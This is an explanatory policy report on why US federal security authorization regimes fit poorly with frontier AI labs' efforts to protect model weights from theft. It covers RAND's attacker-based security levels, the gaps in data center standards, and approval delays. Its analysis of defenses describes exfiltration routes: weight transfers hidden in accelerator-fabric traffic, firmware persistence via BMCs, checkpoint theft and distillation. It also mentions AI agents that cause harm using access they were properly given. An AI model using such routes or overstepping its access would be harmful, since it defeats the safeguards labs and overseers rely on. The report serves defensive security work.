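# Where government security regimes fit poorly with commercial machine learning infrastructure

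## Weights, attackers and how the US government authorizes a computer system

A US federal agency may run a computer system only after a senior official accepts the risk of running it by signing an authorization to operate (ATO). Before signing, the official reviews how well the system meets a catalogue of security requirements, called controls. Agencies use this procedure for payroll databases, benefits portals and email servers. In recent years some researchers have proposed using the same rules, or the stricter ones for classified information, to stop foreign intelligence services from copying the most capable AI models. Private companies called frontier labs train those models and run them on commercial machines, but the procedure was developed for computers and owners of a different kind.

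### What a thief would take

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model does its task well, so they hold what the model has learned. Software runs an input through the weights to produce an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable software and enough AI chips (accelerators) can run the model without help from the company that trained it.

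Model weights attract thieves because they are expensive to train but cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo said a thief would save at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more counting talent and infrastructure. These are 2024 figures, and he expected training costs to keep rising.

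A state may also want its own copy of a model to avoid the lab's oversight. A lab that serves a model over the internet can refuse a request, log it, or close the account behind it. The lab can do none of this when the model runs on someone else's machines, so the state can use it for cyberattacks with nobody monitoring it. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, describes unreleased models as especially valuable targets. It supports its warning about Chinese hackers with a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that China-related activity rose 150 percent in 2024. That figure covers every type of intrusion the company observed, so it measures the overall amount of activity and gives little indication of whether the hackers were after weights.

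There is little public evidence that states have stolen model weights. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, of someone irreversibly leaking one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. No public account ties either leak to a government. The expectation that states will steal weights rests mainly on past attacks on other organizations that spent heavily on security. RAND's examples include several US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear program and Google.

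RAND gave two reasons for giving the weights particular protection among a lab's secrets. They are the end product of all the money, data and know-how, and they are easier to guard than the rest. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect), but nobody can memorize several terabytes of numbers, and few employees need to read the weights directly. Their size also slows a thief, who needs eleven and a half days to copy each terabyte if only one megabyte per second can get past the monitors. The know-how is harder to contain, and a separate RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers it with its own set of levels.

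### Five attackers, five security levels

Calling a system secure means little without specifying the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and sorted attacking operations into five classes by their people, time, money and existing access. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop the weakest class, and SL5 the strongest. RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and had experts score from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each class. It included a security measure in a level if the measure blocked an attack that scored above 1 for that level's attacker.

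RAND's 2024 definitions of the attackers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce, run as follows.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months (an insider has fewer resources but real access) | Up to $1 million |
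| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Besides larger budgets, SL4 and SL5 attackers can draw on legal cover, intercepted communications and infrastructure that the state has already paid for. The most capable states can mount more than a hundred SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations.

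RAND is less confident in the security levels meant for stronger attackers. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations in its row, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

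### From category to signature

The federal procedure starts instead from how much harm a breach would do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes the government's civilian security standards, lays out seven steps in its Risk Management Framework: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize, and monitor. An agency that wanted to run a language model to summarize disability claims, for example, would follow these steps.

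In its quick-start guide, NIST (2024) asks the agency to prepare by naming the people who will carry out the process and deciding how much risk it will tolerate. The guide defines controls as the countermeasures that protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of a system and its information, or that manage privacy risks. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the information, integrity means that nobody can tamper with it, and availability means that the system works when people need it.

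Next the agency categorizes the system. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a 2004 standard usually cited as FIPS 199, has the agency rate each of the three properties separately. The rating is low if a failure would have a limited adverse effect on the agency or on individuals, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. A leak of claimants' medical records would be serious, and so would falsified summaries, while an outage would merely slow the staff down. The category comes out as

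{(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

and the worst of the three ratings decides, so the whole system counts as moderate.

FIPS 199 rates a system by the damage a breach would do, whereas RAND's levels are based on the attacker the system should withstand. A frontier model's weights might well rate high for confidentiality, but so do many systems that no foreign intelligence service would spend a billion dollars to enter, and FIPS 199 has no rating above high to distinguish the weights.

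An agency selects security controls based on the system's category. NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS 200)* requires agencies to apply controls from NIST Special Publication 800-53, the government's main control catalogue. NIST has sorted part of the catalogue into low, moderate and high baselines, each a starting set for systems of that category. The agency in the example takes the moderate baseline and adjusts it to its own risk assessment. NIST also lets organizations build their own selection, so following the process well involves more than completing a fixed checklist. The catalogue changes over time, and a release in August 2025 added controls and revised others to make software patches more secure and reliable.

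In the implementation step, the agency puts the controls in place and documents how it did so. An assessor then checks whether each control is in place, operates as intended and produces the desired result. For the claims system, the assessor might pull the access logs and try to open a medical record from an account that should not have access to it.

The findings go to the authorizing official in a package of documents. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal health insurance programs, says this package conveys the system's "security and privacy posture." NIST's glossary defines an authorizing official as the person with authority to "formally assume responsibility" for running a system at an acceptable level of risk.

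The signature therefore records a decision about risk and does not guarantee that the system is secure. In a template that the IRS, the federal tax agency, publishes for these decisions, the signer declares the risk to the agency and to individuals "acceptable" and grants the application an authorization to operate "in its existing environment". A separate part of the form sets out the conditions and how the agency will track the repair of known weaknesses. An official can sign while the system still has faults, provided that the official knows about them and accepts them.

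Control CA-6 in the catalogue covers the authorization itself, and CSF Tools' *CA-6* page reprints NIST's guidance on it. The signers, called authorizing officials, explicitly accept the risk that running the system poses to their own organization, to individuals, to other organizations "and the Nation". They either oversee the system's budget or answer for the mission it supports. They must be federal employees because NIST treats authorization as a federal responsibility, so a lab's head of security could copy every other step of the process and still have no authority to sign.

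After an official signs the authorization, the agency keeps checking its controls and renews the authorization at an interval it sets. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) encourages agencies to use this monitoring to keep an authorization current in "near real-time". Many systems still go through the older cycle, in which approval can take months and then lasts for a fixed term.

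### Which rules apply where

Agencies must follow the steps above because the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes them responsible for securing their systems and a White House budget office circular requires them to use NIST's framework. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies the same approach to commercial cloud services. A provider goes through one standardized assessment, and many agencies can then rely on the result.

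The Defense Department grades cloud services by impact level. Level 2 covers information fit for public release, levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified material, and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Classified systems are a subset of national security systems, to which NIST's standards apply only if the officials responsible for those systems approve them. In practice those officials use much of NIST's control catalogue. Other rules require each person to have a security clearance and a need to know, and the most sensitive intelligence must be kept in specially accredited rooms.

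### Two problems that share a vocabulary

Discussions of AI and government security often run together two situations that have little in common legally.

In one case, a lab wants to sell to the government and must get its model approved to run on government networks or in a cloud that agencies use. The rules are binding here, so an agency may not use the product unless the lab or its cloud provider has the authorization. The rules mainly protect the government's information, such as the claimants' records in the example or a military planner's prompts.

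In the other case, a lab wants to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing its weights, which are stored on machines it owns or rents. The federal procedure generally does not cover a private company's assets on private computers. NIST says organizations outside government may use the framework "on a voluntary basis".

A lab can get a system authorized for government use without making its model weights any safer from attackers. An authorization covers a defined set of hardware, software and connections, called the authorization boundary. The boundary might include the version of a chatbot that federal employees use but none of the research cluster where engineers are training the next model. The two problems overlap when a lab installs a model inside a classified network, because the network's protections also cover that copy of the weights. The lab's other copies are no safer than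 before.

As of October 2026, no US federal statute requires a lab to take its training systems through NIST's steps, but some laws do apply to a lab's own weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft, though each company decides what its framework contains. The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models but does not list specific controls. A lab that holds sensitive government information under a defense contract has to meet detailed federal requirements, but only on the systems that store that information. Otherwise, labs rely on their own published safety policies, which they can change.

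People who work on weight security do use the federal rules as a template. RAND's SL3 includes the measures in NIST Special Publication 800-171, which the government imposes on contractors that hold controlled unclassified information. SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest of the program's baselines. At SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to what Top Secret and compartmented intelligence receives. Each of these is one of many measures, and RAND warns that its levels are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A later RAND report examined how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, for ideas about how government could strengthen security at the labs. The proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its target from RAND's 2024 report and argues that frontier AI needs its own data center standards, which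 suit the use and which their maintainers can update.

Anyone who borrows the template also takes on the conditions it grew up under. Five of them matter for AI companies:

1. The system changes slowly. An official who approves an application "in its existing environment" expects that environment to be recognizable next year.
2. The system sits at a single site, or at least inside a boundary that somebody can draw and guard. RAND had to plan for five settings at once: training, research, the lab's internal use, public access over the internet, and copies on customers' premises.
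3. The government has vetted the people inside, and each of them needs the information for the job. Ordinary civilian systems ask for less than this, but it is the foundation of the classified rules that SL5 invokes.
4. Public money pays for the protection. The official who accepts the risk often oversees the budget as well, and no competitor gains customers while the agency waits for approval.
5. A system that meets its controls will stop its attackers. NIST does not claim this, since the official signs precisely because some risk remains, but the assumption slips in whenever somebody offers an authorization as proof that a system is safe from a foreign intelligence service.

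## What existing control lists leave out of an AI training cluster

An assessor tests each control against whatever lies within the authorization boundary. This works well for familiar components such as servers, user accounts, databases and firewalls. A cluster that trains a frontier model has all of these, so much of NIST's control catalogue applies to it with little change. But most of the cluster's traffic runs over an internal network without firewalls, and the training software saves new copies of the model throughout the run.

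### Inside a training cluster

A frontier model is too large for one accelerator, so engineers spread the weights and the training data over thousands of them. Each accelerator processes a small batch of data and calculates gradients, which are proposed changes to the weights that would reduce the model's errors. The accelerators combine their gradients over the network, update the weights and start on the next batch. They work in step, so a delay at one holds up the rest.

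*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing environment of an AI data center into four zones. NIST published the paper as draft SP 800-239 in July 2026.

The computing zone holds the accelerators. Each server contains several, joined by very fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink, and a second high-speed network joins the servers across racks. These networks use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the second machine's operating system. In a draft glossary submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, "AI fabric" means this dedicated network between accelerators, as distinct from the front-end network that carries management and storage traffic.

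The data storage zone holds the training data and the checkpoints. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware at this scale fails every day and sometimes every hour. One failed server can halt a run that takes weeks, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the run can restart. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights at that moment.

Researchers log in through the access zone, where transfer machines bring in data from outside. If the site also answers customers' requests, an AI gateway checks each request and routes it to a suitable server.

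Administrators use the management zone to schedule jobs, configure machines and watch for faults. They reach each server through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that works independently of the server's operating system. An administrator can use the BMC to restart the machine or replace its firmware, the built-in software that starts and operates the hardware. The BMCs have their own network.

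The hardware runs several layers of software: Nvidia's CUDA or an equivalent to drive the accelerators, a library such as PyTorch to build and train the model, further libraries to split the work, and a scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes to assign it to machines. Some of this software is proprietary and some is open source. An attacker can enter through any layer. In December 2022, for example, somebody planted a malicious package named torchtriton among PyTorch's dependencies.

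### Six gaps in the standards

*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, published in February 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, surveys widely used security standards to find where their assumptions do not hold for AI training. It covers NIST's 800-53 catalogue, 800-171 rules for contractors, Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (a general guide to managing cyber risk) and AI Risk Management Framework. It also covers ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for running a security program; SOC 2, an audit report that service companies show their customers; and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

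The foundation analyzed only sites that train frontier models and have a single owner and a single user, which is the simplest case. A lab that rents machines from a cloud company, or serves customers from the same site, has further problems that the foundation left to later work.

The foundation found that the commonly used standards have "proven to be effective for the environments for which they were designed", and that many of their control families still apply directly. A lab can require a second factor at login, log who opens which file, lock the server room and close the accounts of people who leave, much as a bank would. But the foundation also found that the standards were not written for AI training, and it listed six gaps. It worked from documents, so the list identifies missing guidance but does not show how easily an attacker could exploit the gaps.

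The first problem is that conventional defenses concentrate on data entering or leaving a site (north-south traffic), while the vast majority of data in a training cluster moves between machines inside it (east-west traffic). Security teams normally contain an intruder by dividing the internal network into segments and scanning what passes between them. The foundation thinks both methods lose much of their value on an accelerator fabric, which has no points where a scanner could inspect traffic and block it.

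A break-in on the management network is worse than one on an ordinary server, because an intruder who controls the systems that manage firmware, scheduling or the fabric can reach many machines at once instead of having to work from one to the next. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating this network and treating it as "Tier-0", the label security teams give to the systems that control all the others.

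Buyers also have to trust a lot of hardware that they cannot easily examine. Accelerators, network cards and switches all run their own firmware, and few companies make the AI-specific parts, so customers have little leverage to demand better security. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that AI data centers depend on some components made in China, and recommends that governments map these dependencies and move the supply chains elsewhere.

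Engineers keep checkpoints as backups, but a thief could use one as a portable copy of the model. Ordinary access controls and logs work on checkpoint storage. The difficulty comes earlier, when someone decides how sensitive each system is. In the foundation's view, none of the surveyed standards sufficiently covers access to checkpoints or their integrity, and a lab that files checkpoints with its other backups will protect them like backups. The foundation wants labs to name weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets and to treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

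Detecting and responding to attacks is harder in a training cluster than in an office. Monitoring tools that work in an office may not keep up with the cluster's network fabric. When security staff suspect a laptop, they disconnect it, but disconnecting one server can halt a whole training run. At an assumed $2 per accelerator per hour, each idle day costs a cluster of 50,000 accelerators $2.4 million, and staff must weigh that loss against an alarm that may be false. The foundation also found no common vocabulary for the events staff are looking for, such as the theft of weights, tampering with a checkpoint or the poisoning of a training run.

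NIST plans to address part of this by revising SP 800-61, its core guide to handling security incidents, and examining how organizations should keep logs for AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The revised guide would have one part on attacks on AI systems and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction. For now, a lab that discovers a tampered checkpoint has to write its own procedure.

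The last gap is protection against spies near the building. Electronic equipment gives off signals, known as emanations, that a well-equipped listener can sometimes recover information from. The foundation says data center standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against this unless the site handles classified material. Power and cooling equipment also becomes a more important target when the attacker is a state.

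As an interim measure, the foundation proposes starting from NIST's high baseline and writing additions for the parts of a cluster that the baseline does not fit. Until those additions exist, the foundation says, labs and operators must either treat their clusters like ordinary data centers or improvise.

### NIST's comparison with scientific supercomputers

Much of this machinery is older than frontier AI. Supercomputers used to simulate weather, materials and nuclear reactions also have accelerators, RDMA networks and several tiers of storage. NIST adapted its controls to such machines in May 2026, when Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published supplementary guidance for 60 controls. Several contributors to the guidance work at US national laboratories. Guo and Tomlinson build on that work and ask how an AI data center differs.

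The comparison suggests that the engineering problem labs face is at least partly familiar. The four zones come from NIST's earlier description of supercomputers, and their makeup is similar in AI clusters. But the supercomputer guidance starts from the moderate baseline, one level below the baseline the Foundation for American Innovation recommends for AI training.

Supercomputers and AI data centers differ most in their access zones. A supercomputer mainly serves scientists with accounts, whereas an AI data center may take requests from the public, fetch outside documents while composing an answer, and exchange data with other companies' systems. Guo and Tomlinson say this exposes the zone to greater threats. Some of these threats involve no break-in. In a distillation attack, for example, a customer sends a model many ordinary-looking requests and trains a cheaper model on the answers,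 creating an imitation without access to the weights.

Sharing creates other problems, which the think tank's single-user scope excluded. Cloud operators keep accelerators busy by dividing them among customers. If the operator does not clear an accelerator's memory after one customer's job, the next customer may be able to read what remains. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which customers want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator needs protection from malicious code customers might run.

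Some analysts count attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data center. Firmware runs beneath the operating system with high privileges, so many ordinary security tools cannot see it. An attacker might take over a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) through an insecure remote interface, then alter the UEFI, the firmware that starts the machine and loads the operating system. Staff who discover an intrusion usually wipe the server and reinstall its software, but malicious code in the UEFI can survive a wipe, a new hard drive and a factory reset. An attacker can also reach the UEFI by renting a whole physical server from a cloud company, and the malicious code could still be there when a later customer rents the same machine.

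Some defective chips pass factory tests and occasionally return a wrong result without an error message. Guo and Tomlinson list this "silent data corruption" as a threat in its own right. It also makes sabotage harder to recognize, because engineers who find wrong numbers in a training run may reasonably blame a faulty chip.

In the draft, Guo and Tomlinson argue that insiders include AI agents as well as people, because agents carry out tasks on their own. An agent that writes code on a research cluster may hold the same permissions as the engineer who started it. The draft proposes that a human approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service, but offers little else specific to agents.

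Existing definitions of a security incident fit badly when an AI agent does damage using access it was properly given. FISMA defines an incident as an event that endangers a system or its information without lawful authority, or that violates law or security policy. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the definitions in FISMA and SP 800-61 do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary of companies' submissions, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

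Guo and Tomlinson conclude, as the think tank did, that AI data centers lack "established standards, guidelines, and best practices." Their draft does not yet fill this gap, because it describes threats and suggests general measures without assigning controls from the catalogue to them. They also leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the operating staff to a related project. They raise two other concerns, that audits capture a single moment and that training runs span several sites. These involve assumptions about time and place, not only equipment.

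NIST took comments on the draft until September 25, 2026, and does not appear to have published a revised version or the comments since. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), warned companies that the voluntary guidance could later enter federal contracts, as the 800-53 catalogue did. It also noted that the draft calls security a shared responsibility but mostly covers what operators should do. Wiley Rein helps companies prepare comments for NIST, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the risk, although the precedent it cites is real.

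### One control on an accelerator network

Control SC-7, on boundary protection, can fit one part of a cluster and fail in another. The official text, in FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*, requires an organization to monitor and control communications at the system's external connections and at "key internal managed interfaces", to put components that the public can reach on separate subnetworks, and to connect to outside networks only through boundary protection devices. myctrl.tools' *Boundary Protection* reproduces NIST's guidance, which counts gateways, routers, firewalls and encrypted tunnels among the managed interfaces. The control is in all three baselines, so it applies even to low-rated systems.

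SC-7 works as intended at the outer edge of a training cluster. The lab can route every login and data transfer through a few gateways, log the connections and block everything else. If the site also serves customers, the AI gateway separates the public from the servers that hold the weights. FedRAMP accepts any technical separation that stops traffic from crossing without inspection and authorization.

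An assessor would then examine the internal interfaces, including the fabric. Suppose the fabric connects 10,000 accelerators that each send 400 gigabits per second at full load, or four petabits per second in total. If each firewall could inspect a terabit per second, the lab would need 4,000 of them, and each would add delay to a process in which every accelerator waits for the slowest. Monitoring software on the servers does not solve the problem either, because RDMA transfers bypass the operating system of the machine whose memory they read or write.

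Even faster firewalls would have little to detect, because the network's normal traffic consists of gradients, pieces of weights and intermediate results. An intruder who controls one server in the job may be able to collect pieces of the model from the others, in transfers that closely resemble training. A lab can keep two jobs apart by setting simple rules in the network's switches about which machines may communicate. Within one job, however, the machines have to exchange data freely, so a rule that blocked much of that traffic would stop the training.

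SC-7 covers "key" internal interfaces, and the organization has some discretion over which ones are key. If it names the gateways but not the fabric, an assessor could find the control satisfied even though nobody monitors the traffic among the accelerators.

The lab can use other protections instead of inspection, such as checking machines before they join the fabric. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that verifies a machine's firmware and software before they run. They combine it with "zero trust", an approach in which every user, device and program must repeatedly prove it is allowed access. Confidential computing could also protect the weights inside the machine by keeping them encrypted and isolated from the operating system and the data center's staff while the accelerators use them.

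The lab can also watch the pattern of traffic without reading its contents. Guo and Tomlinson recommend monitoring which processes communicate with each other inside the cluster. Counting the data that passes between two machines takes far less work than scanning it, so this recommendation need not conflict with the Foundation for American Innovation's doubts about monitoring at such speeds. Training repeats nearly the same exchanges at every step, so a large transfer to an unexpected machine should stand out. Neither source includes measurements of how often this would catch an intruder.

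The strongest substitute is probably a limit on how fast data can leave the site. A terabyte crosses one of the 400-gigabit links in 20 seconds, but would take eleven and a half days at RAND's exit rate of one megabyte per second. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that high-security sites limit the speed of their gateways in this way. The protection weakens as models take up less space. A model with a trillion weights fills four terabytes in the traditional 32-bit format and would take 46 days to copy out. AI chips increasingly work with 8-bit numbers, and a copy in that format would take eleven and a half days.

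A limit on outbound transfer speed helps only if the lab applies it to every route out of the cluster, including the management network and the connections to checkpoint storage. The checks on machines confirm what software a machine started with, so they may miss an attacker who takes it over afterwards.

Sites that only run finished models can adopt stricter controls than training clusters. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which operators could build today with proven technology. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because these restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. Fixed software would be especially hard to adopt in a training cluster, where engineers keep changing the training code.

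## Approval cycles against the pace of hardware and software change

Engineers change the software on an AI cluster constantly, but an authorization describes the system as it was when assessed. Three durations are involved: how long an authorization takes to get, how long it stays valid, and how long it takes to build a site that meets the rules. People who doubt that federal rules suit AI companies often combine the three when they describe the problem as multi-year accreditation against monthly change. A slow approval keeps a new system out of use. A long validity period delays nothing, but the evidence supporting the authorization becomes outdated. Construction time matters only to a lab that needs a new site.

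### How long it takes to get an authorization

Good data on approval times does not seem to exist. For *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) searched public and government-internal repositories for baseline figures and found none for the whole process or any stage of it. The available estimates differ partly because people start and stop counting at different points. Carroll thinks new commercial suppliers lose the most time in the first half of the military process, so a count that begins when the approving official receives a finished package would miss much of the wait.

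Most published figures for approval times are remarks by people who want the process changed. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said in April 2025 that approval took months or years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. She was announcing a faster replacement. The magazine's own estimate for the Air Force's procedure was weeks or months. Hunt (2025) wrote in *The Pentagon’s software approval process is broken. Here’s how to fix it* that military users often wait "months, even years". For FedRAMP, the program for commercial cloud services, people usually quote 12 to 18 months from first contact to authorization.

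Some of the longest waits may consist of several approvals in a row. An authorization covers people and procedures as well as technology, so a second program using the same software for a different mission currently needs its own, Carroll notes. If three programs sought approval one after another and each approval took six months, the third would get the software after a year and a half.

For *Cloud Security* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, asked six agencies and 13 cloud companies what hindered them in the approval process. Both groups complained of slow responses from others involved. Companies struggled to find an agency to sponsor them, and agencies lacked the staff and money to do so. Agencies also reported that some companies arrived with incomplete documents, and companies said they had to update their infrastructure to meet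 federal requirements. Those updates also take time, but they are part of what the government wants from the process, and faster approval decisions would not eliminate them.

Administrative decisions can add delay unrelated to a system's security. In a September letter, the House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that the government had closed one FedRAMP path before opening a replacement, leaving companies in limbo after they had already invested time and money. The committee was Republican-led and the administration Democratic, but such a gap would slow applicants under any administration.

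### How long it lasts, and how long a site takes to build

The term "multi-year" best describes how long a security authorization stays valid. Defense Department rules generally limit an authorization to three years unless the system has a suitable monitoring program, and White House rules long required civilian agencies to renew at least every three years. FedRAMP authorizations have no three-year expiry date, but the provider has to report regularly and bring in an outside assessor every year.

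A system can change during a three-year authorization, but the assessor's findings describe it at a single moment. Guo and Tomlinson say in their NIST draft that traditional audits rely on "point-in-time snapshots", whereas AI systems change through frequent model updates and in other ways. They want automated logging at every point where someone or something touches the data, with records that trace the data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. They add that the logging must not slow down the computing, which is hard on a network that moves petabits per second.

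Published figures are even scarcer for accredited facilities. Under the rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, officials review the security plan before construction starts and inspect the finished room before anyone may use it. Both steps add time to ordinary construction. For comparison, xAI said in 2024 that it had set up a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in an existing factory building in Memphis in 122 days. A purpose-built secure data center could plausibly take several years, but there is no measured average to support a firmer estimate.

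### How fast the parts of an AI system change

A lab's models change every few months. Anthropic, for example, released new Claude models on six dates in 2025. The software that serves a model changes more often. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine (the program that runs inputs through the weights), had a major numbered release about every two months in 2025, with smaller releases in between. Nvidia published security fixes for its GPU drivers in January, April, July and October that year. Firmware generally changes less often, because a failed update can disable the machine.

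Chips change much more slowly than software. Nvidia began shipping its H100 accelerator in late 2022 and the next generation, Blackwell, around the end of 2024. Nvidia has since moved to a yearly schedule for new products, but labs keep older chips in service for years. A three-year authorization might span two or three new generations of chip and a hundred or more software updates.

The constant hardware failures in a large cluster are easier to accommodate. Replacing a broken server with an identical one does not change the system's design, so the authorization can cover spare parts in advance. Otherwise, operators would have to consult the authorizing official every day.

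Government software also changes. GAO found in February 2023 that five of eight major Defense Department business systems in active development delivered software at least every six months. AI clusters change faster, but even the department's own programs would struggle if every release had to wait a year for approval.

### Which changes need a new review

NIST's 2018 guide to the Risk Management Framework defines a significant change as one that is likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy. Its examples include a new or upgraded operating system, application or hardware platform, a change to the system's network ports or services, and a change to its cryptographic modules. These examples would cover most updates to an AI cluster, but they count as significant only if they are likely to have that effect, and the agency applying the framework decides which ones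 do.

Before the Defense Department introduced continuous authorization in 2022, a developer who wanted to make a significant update first had to submit a package showing how the modified system would comply, according to FedTech (2025). The old version stayed in service while officials reviewed the package.

The definition is hard to apply to AI models. New weights may run on the same servers with the same software, so a reviewer who looks only at the equipment sees little change. But if the new model can run code or search files and the old one could not, the system handles information differently. Carroll points out that an official's authorization covers how users work with a system and its data. On that reasoning, a new model with new abilities should get a review even if the machines are the same.

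Encryption has its own approval process. Federal agencies must protect sensitive information with cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting, that have passed tests in a program NIST runs with the Canadian government. Each certificate lists the exact version of the module and the platforms it was tested on. When the vendor changes the code, the old certificate does not automatically cover the new version. Minor changes can take a shorter route, but a full validation can take more than a year, and NIST has acknowledged that this is often too long for industry.

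When a researcher finds a flaw in a validated cryptographic module, the operator can keep the flawed version, which has a certificate, or install the repaired version, which may not have one yet. In 2025 FedRAMP gave cloud providers more freedom to use the repaired version. The problem also affects AI hardware, because recent accelerators can encrypt data themselves. A customer who wants to rely on that feature under federal rules has to wait for its validation, even if the authorizing official is ready to sign the authorization.

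### A year in one serving cluster

As an example of these effects, a hypothetical cluster serves one lab's model to federal employees. The lab's commercial customers get every update to the model on the day of release. Every month, engineers install operating system patches and a new release of the inference engine on the federal cluster. The table lists the other changes in an invented but realistic year and marks those that a reasonable official might want to review before use.

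| Month | Change | Review first? |
|---|---|---|
| January | GPU driver update | No |
| February | New model | Yes |
| March | Server firmware update | No |
| April | GPU driver update | No |
| May | New model | Yes |
| June | Inference engine release that adds a network service | Yes |
| July | GPU driver update | No |
| August | New model | Yes |
| September | Server firmware update | No |
| September | New version of the cryptographic module | Yes |
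| October | GPU driver update | No |
| October | Servers with a new generation of accelerator | Yes |
| November | New model | Yes |
| December | Only the monthly updates | No |

The year's 36 changes are 12 operating system patches, 12 inference engine releases, four driver updates, two firmware updates, four models, one cryptographic module and one generation of accelerator. Seven of the 36 need a review.

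If a new model arrives every 90 days, each review starts on the day of release, and several reviews can run at once, then the average number of versions by which the federal cluster trails the commercial service is the review time in days divided by 90.

| Review time | How far the federal cluster lags on models |
|---|---|
| 30 days | One version behind for a third of the year, otherwise current |
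| 90 days | One version behind all year |
| 180 days | Two versions behind all year |
| 360 days | Four versions behind all year |

The first row uses the Pentagon's 30-day target for faster approvals. The lag grows if a single team handles one model at a time. With 180-day reviews, the team would have to skip every other model, and the cluster would alternate between being two and three versions behind.

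June's change can also delay later updates. If the review of the new network service takes 90 days, the July and August releases of the inference engine may have to wait too, because they build on June's. Neither release needed its own review, and the wait could hold up security fixes. The delay is avoidable only if the engine's developers keep fixing the older version or let customers turn the new service off.

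With 180-day reviews, the new accelerators would enter service in April. The delay is significant, but it matters less for chips that last several years than for a model the lab replaces every quarter. If the cryptographic module took a year to validate, the cluster could not rely on it until the following September, however quickly the official worked.

The delay depends largely on which changes the official treats as significant. If seven changes a year each need a 90-day review, fewer than two reviews are in progress on average. If the official required a review of all 36 changes, the average would be nine, and every monthly patch would be three months late. The complaint about multi-year accreditation does not cover this choice, which can do more harm than a long validity period.

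### Delay and security patches

Slow approval can leave a system with known faults. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who recalled "critical fixes" for known operational problems "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process", and who believed that software was the reason civilians had died. This is one person's account of operational faults, so it does not show how often security patches are delayed in the same way. The usual rules favor prompt security patching. FedRAMP has traditionally given providers 30 days to repair high-risk flaws, and an official can treat a routine patch as an insignificant change.

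Guo and Tomlinson say the mean time-to-exploit, the gap between the public disclosure of a software flaw and the first confirmed attack that uses it, has decreased "by more than 1,000 since 2018", but they give no unit. Their source is Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. Its *Methodology* lists a mean of 830 days for flaws catalogued in 2018, so the mean cannot have dropped by 1,000 days. They more likely mean a thousandfold drop.

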